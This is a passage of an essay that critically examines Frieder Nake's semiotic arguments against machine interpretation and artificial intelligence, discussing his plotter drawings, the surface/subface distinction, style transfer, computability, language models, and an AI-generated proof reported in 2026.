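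Nöth's other test is purpose. Peirce describes a hunter who aims a little ahead of a flying eagle. The hunter pursues a goal that he could reach in several ways, whereas only mechanical causes act on the bullet once it has left the rifle. In 2001 Nöth concluded that self-guiding missiles must be genuine semiotic machines because they hit their targets better than any hunter. But accuracy doesn't establish purpose, and in 2008 he wrote that a computer which controls a missile has no purposes. His other example from 2001, a robot that learns from its own experience and rebuilds its program to do better, is stronger. By 2008 he found only rudiments of sign processes in machines that learn and correct themselves, but he thought that only "dualists", who draw a sharp line between mind and matter, would refuse to imagine more.

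Peirce's definition of the interpretant seems to make it even easier to attribute interpretation to the machine. Nöth (1997) stresses that an interpretant is always a new sign that translates an earlier one, and a program that turns *Bank* into "bench" does produce a translation. *Genuine Triadicity in Computation, Cognition and Consciousness* (Lidov 2019) gives a reason for caution. Peirce insisted that representation is a relation of three things that no combination of two-part relations can replace, and Lidov thinks that *describing* a stimulus and its response in three-part terms proves nothing. Anyone who credits the translation program with an interpretant therefore has to show that the third term affects what the machine does.

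The learning robot is the harder case for Nake. He can say that its learning is a computable procedure that somebody wrote, so every change it makes to its program is as fixed as the response to a double-click. But determination, as he defined it, needs a meaning set beforehand. The robot's designers set the procedure for learning, and may have no idea what a bench will come to mean in its behaviour after a year in the park.

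## The computed picture: Nake's case against artificial intelligence

Nake's best-known drawing is probably *13/9/65 Nr. 2*, also titled *Homage to Paul Klee*. Crooked lines run from left to right across a sheet 40 centimetres square, dividing it into bands. Bundles of upright or slanting strokes fill parts of the bands, with a few circles among them. The plotter took about four hours to draw it. In their 2005 essay on the computer image, Nake and Grabowski count four forms in which the drawing exists: the ink on paper, the punched tape that controlled the plotter, a second tape with the program that produced the first, and the written draft of the program. They would not count the idea in Nake's head as a fifth, because nobody can perceive it.

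Nake set only the probabilities, not the particular lines, so the program describes a whole class of drawings, and the sheet on the wall is one of them. For the bands, the program first picks the distances between the bends at random within limits. Suppose a line starts on the left edge at height y₁ and the first bend lies at x₁. The program picks a slope w₁ and runs the line to (x₁, y₁ + w₁x₁). There it picks a new slope w₂ and goes on to (x₂, y₁ + w₁x₁ + w₂(x₂ − x₁)), and so on to the right edge. If the distances were equal and all slopes were zero, the result would be ordinary graph paper.

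### Surface and subface

In 2004 Nake, Grabowski and Matthias Krauß made an interactive version. Two visitors sit at a bistro table with a screen in its top and pull at the lines with electronic pens, and the rest of the drawing follows as if held together by springs. Nake calls the picture on such a screen the *surface* and its counterpart in the machine the *subface*. In an essay in *Paradoxes of Interactivity* (Seifert, Kim and Moore 2008), he explains that the subface is the display buffer, a part of the memory whose contents correspond one to one to the image on the screen. The visitors see only the lines, and the program changes only the numbers in the buffer. Nake and Grabowski (2004) generalize this in *The Interface as Sign and as Aesthetic Event*: people can see the external side but the computer cannot manipulate it, and the computer can manipulate the internal side but people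 cannot see it.

Another program by Krauß shows how differently the two parties deal with one picture. The user drags a small copy of a painting by the artist Manfred Mohr across the screen. At the left it looks like the painting, and at the right it has turned into a chart of coloured squares that keeps only the information about which areas touch. In between, the program calculates

P(x) = (1 − x) P(0) + x P(1),

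where P(0) is the painting, P(1) the chart and x the position of the slider. A quarter of the way along, the program mixes three parts of painting with one part of chart. Nake imagines an art historian who uses the device because Mohr derived his pictures from a six-dimensional cube, which nobody can visualize. She watches the shapes untangle and begins to guess how the painting hangs together. The program receives a value for x and evaluates the formula.

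Surface and subface correspond to the intentional and the causal interpretant, but Nake does not equate them. Both faces belong to the machine, whereas the intentional interpretant exists only when somebody looks.

The barrier between surface and subface is weaker than it sounds. A programmer can print out the buffer and read the numbers, and an engineer can point a camera at the screen and feed the picture back into the computer. Nake could answer that the printout is another surface and the camera's data another subface. That is fair, but it makes the barrier a matter of definition. If the surface is whatever a person perceives and the subface is whatever a program processes, Nake cannot use the two terms to show that a program cannot recognize what a picture depicts.

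### Van Gogh without van Gogh

In a 2019 interview for the journal *Arts*, the artist and technologist G. W. Smith asked Nake whether he wasn't astonished that software could now capture van Gogh's style and apply it to any photograph. Smith was referring to a method that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had published in 2015. It uses a *neural network*, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on examples. This one had been trained to recognize objects in photographs, and its units respond to patterns such as edges or patches of colour.

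For the style, the program records how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together in the van Gogh, regardless of where. For the content, it records which patterns occur where in the photograph. It then starts from an image of random dots and gradually adjusts them until the image comes close to matching both records. A viewer sees a row of houses under van Gogh's swirling sky, while on the subface the program has reduced the difference between tables of numbers.

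Nake called this fantastic work that has little to do with art. "Who believes that style can be peeled off a painting?" he asked. He saw it as an attempt to reduce a dead artist's work habits to computable form, a difficult technical exercise but no more than that. Similarly, he thinks that scientists in general replace a piece of the world with a model, and that what they find out is true of the model.

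If anything, he gave the software too much credit. Van Gogh's work habits would include the order of his strokes, the pressure of his brush and the pictures he scraped off, but the network had only the finished surface, in the form of numbers.

In 1965 Nake had faced the same choice with Klee. He thought about simulating the stroke of Klee's hand and decided it would be stupid even to try. Instead he adopted Klee's maxim that art does not reproduce the visible but makes things visible. This is a good reason for an artist not to imitate, but it applies equally to human copyists, and we don't conclude from it that they understand nothing.

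The van Gogh software is also hard to reconcile with a story that Nake likes to tell. In *Do calculating machines like drawing?*, the announcement of a talk in London, Nake (2018) recounts that an art professor at the opening of Georg Nees's exhibition in February 1965 asked Nees whether he could make his machine draw the way the professor did. Nees thought about it and said yes, "if you tell me how you do it". The professor and his colleagues left, slamming doors. Nake believes that Nees's answer contains all there is to say about artificial intelligence, because only what people make explicit, in computable form, can become a program.

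But van Gogh never told anybody how he did it, and Gatys and his colleagues did not know either. They wrote down how to compare two pictures, and the program extracted the rest from the painting. Nake can correctly reply that their procedure was explicit and computable. But then the condition no longer rules out computing the skills that people have but cannot describe, which were the ones the professor cared about.

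### Is anything new when a program surprises its makers?

Smith also pressed him on *emergence*, the way simple systems can show complicated behaviour that nobody planned. Nake answered that our awe should go to the researchers and engineers, not to the computer. He said that emergent phenomena are implicit in the implementation from the start, though people tend to believe they are totally new. One could in principle list everything a given algorithm does, but in practice, he said, we wait and see, and the computer can always surprise us.

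One of Nake's own drawings is an example. *Think the Image, Don't Make it!* recounts Lieser's conversation with him at a Berlin exhibition in September 2025, where Nake pointed to a spike in a May 1965 plotter drawing of a white circle. The spike appears where the calculation of the curve ran into a problem and had to deviate to continue. It follows strictly from the mathematics, and Nake thinks it defines the whole image. He also said that he always judged the results and threw a lot away, so although the machine produced the spike, he chose to keep it.

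A network's outputs may all be implicit in principle, but nobody will ever list them. Even pictures of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Nake is right that emergence involves no magic, but a result can be implicit and still be new. Every theorem of geometry is implicit in the axioms, yet the people who found the proofs made discoveries.

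### The argument from computability

Behind these remarks stands an argument that Nake stated most fully in his 2022 interview with Amerika. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. A computer carries out only computable functions.
2. Computing is one thing that intelligent beings do, but they can also do things that are not computable.
3. Artificial intelligence runs on computers, so it is a special case of computability.
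4. Intelligence is therefore more than artificial intelligence.

In 2001 Nake and Grabowski called artificial intelligence a "non-issue" that evaporates before anyone can define it properly, since computers handle data and never knowledge. They suggested in a footnote that this may explain why research in the field so often led to good software despite its exaggerated claims. The 2018 announcement describes artificial intelligence as a simulacrum, a reduced and computable copy of human intelligence. In July 2024, Bauman (2024) asked Nake in *Frieder Nake on "Machinic" Miracles* what computation can teach us about being human. Nake answered that computers have "no qualities whatsoever, only quantity", whereas people look for quality and experience it as feeling. In September 2025 he told Lieser that he firmly believes no machine will ever achieve anything comparable to human intuition, which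 he said is possible only in living organisms.

The claim that computers carry out only computable functions is sound, and it covers neural networks, which multiply, add and compare numbers like any other program. Nake's argument therefore depends on the claim that people can do more, which he asserts without proving. Mathematicians know of functions that no program can compute. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. But nobody has shown that people can decide this either, and such functions support Nake's argument only if he can show that people carry them out.

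Nake and Grabowski come closest to giving a reason in their 2004 essay. They write that whenever people hand a task to a machine, some parts remain that nobody can turn into an algorithm, and new tasks of this kind keep appearing. This seems right as history, but it doesn't show that any particular part will never be turned into an algorithm. Imitating a painter's manner, for example, was one such part in 1965 but no longer is.

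In *Neural Networks & Aesthetics*, slides from a workshop he taught, Nake (2020) quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its four authors conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Nake's opposing claim is also a conjecture.

It also has two meanings, which he does not keep apart. In 2022 he spoke of functions that people can carry out and computers cannot. This is a claim about tasks, so a machine that performed them would count against it. In 2024 he spoke of feeling. Someone who says that intelligence includes feeling can accept that a machine may one day do every task and still hold that it lacks something, so no performance would count against that view.

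### Meaning without a mind

Nake does not seem to have commented publicly on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, so applying his theory to them means extending it. When Bauman asked him about art made with neural networks, he talked about the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammars of the 1950s and the texts that Theo Lutz generated by computer in Stuttgart in 1959. He said he wasn't familiar with the technology in current gallery shows.

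Bajohr's *Dumb Meaning* (2023) starts from a position close to Nake's. People long regarded computers as machines that handle only syntax, and Bajohr agrees that this is true of older programs. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by moving words between empty slots, and it would have treated any other verb the same way as "hate".

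Language models represent each word by a long list of numbers, a *vector*, based on the words that appear near it in the training texts. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Nobody entered the concept of gender; the model picked it up in training from the way people write. Image generators such as DALL·E 2 also link words to pictures, using a model that learns from many captioned photographs which captions fit which images. Unlike a word, a photograph of a cat has a causal connection to a cat.

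Bajohr calls the result *dumb meaning*. It arises from correlations, without a mind. He does not think such a model knows what its words name or could find its way around in the world, but he considers dumb meaning far more than syntax.

Bajohr's examples count against Nake's 2022 statement that a computer touches nothing of a sign's semantics. Nake defines semantics as concerning conventional meaning, the kind a dictionary records, and this includes the relation between "king" and "queen". The model uses its numbers to complete a sentence about a queen with "her", without a reader's help. This weakens an objection Nake could make, that the computer has only numbers and a reader is needed to see gender in them. But the examples lack pragmatics, which requires somebody with a purpose to whom it matters that the sentence is about a queen. Nake considers pragmatics central, so he could give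 up the word "syntactics" and keep his main thesis.

### Context and chance

Nake defined determination, in the case of the folder icon, to mean that only one result is possible. A language model seems to break this rule, because it often gives different answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word), and a small additional program then draws one. Suppose that after "They met on the", "bench" has a probability of 0.4 and "bridge" of 0.3. The program produces a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.4 or less, it prints "bench". If the number is above 0.4 but no more than 0.7, it prints "bridge", and so on through the list.

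Nake told Lieser that a computer's random numbers are calculated and therefore not random, and that computer scientists should stop talking about randomness altogether. His 2020 workshop slides give a small example: start with 7, multiply by 11, divide by 23 and keep the remainder, then repeat with the remainder. This produces 7, 8, 19, 2, 22, 12, 17, 3 and so on (the slide accidentally leaves out 2, 22 and 12). The series looks disorderly, but after 22 steps it returns to 7 and repeats. A year before speaking to Lieser, Nake had called randomness the machine's counterpart to human intuition, though he said he meant this as a little provocation.

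His theory can accommodate the varying answers, because the earlier conversation and the random generator's starting value are both input. The same model gives the same answer if it receives the same text and starting value and the arithmetic runs in the same order. Some computers draw random numbers from physical noise instead of a formula. Nake accepted in 2022 that the environment may supply a program's data without human interference, so he could count the noise as input too. Chance would not help the machine's defenders, since a die also gives varying results without interpreting anything.

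But a person's context can be counted as input too. The art historian sees more in Mohr's painting on Tuesday than she did on Monday, and Nake would say that she interprets it in a new context. One could also say that her memory and mood are further input, and that she would see the same thing again if she were in exactly the same state, though nobody can test this. If Nake counts context as input when a machine uses it and as interpretation when a person does, he has described the two cases differently without showing that they differ.

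### A theorem from October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, in 2002. It involves colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule that, for each colour at one end, permits exactly one colour at the other. In some networks 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once, while in others not even 1 per cent can. According to the conjecture, if there are enough colours, telling these two kinds of network apart is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It follows that for many practical problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate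 methods is NP-hard.

Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Several of Nake's claims look weaker after this proof. On the slides for his London talk, *do calculating machines like drawing?*, he wrote that in computing "top performance is replaced by good standard", while the top performers move on to new horizons. Here the machine found a proof before any of them did. Nees's condition fails more plainly than it did with van Gogh, since no mathematician knew a proof to explain to the machine. The advice to credit the engineers also seems strained, since they hadn't found such a proof either. They deserve credit for the system, but crediting them with the proof would be like crediting a mathematician's teachers with her theorems.

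Nake's remarks on creativity and intuition need the same distinction as his claim that people can do more than compute. He told Amerika that creativity exists only in the interpreting human mind, not in the computer. If creativity means producing something that an expert in the field recognizes as new, the construction that Moshkovitz described counts against him. If intuition means finding a promising idea without going through all the possibilities, the system must have something that does the same job, because there are far too many possibilities to go through. Nake can still say that intuition is a hunch felt by a living being, but then he is no longer claiming that there is anything a machine cannot find.

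The proof does not weaken the claim that computers carry out only computable functions, and even illustrates it. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs purely by their form. In principle, a very simple program could write out all possible strings of symbols in order of length, have Lean check each one, and eventually arrive at a proof of the conjecture, though this would take far too long to be practical. Finding the proof was therefore never beyond computability, and Nake's theory gave no reason to think it was. If Nake considered the question at all, he underestimated how much of the work that people call intelligent is computable.

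The proof also doesn't show whether the system meant anything by it. A mathematician who proves such a theorem may have cared about it for twenty years, and Nake would look for the meaning in her relationship to the theorem. Lean checks her proof and the machine's by the same criteria, which don't include whether the prover cared about the theorem.
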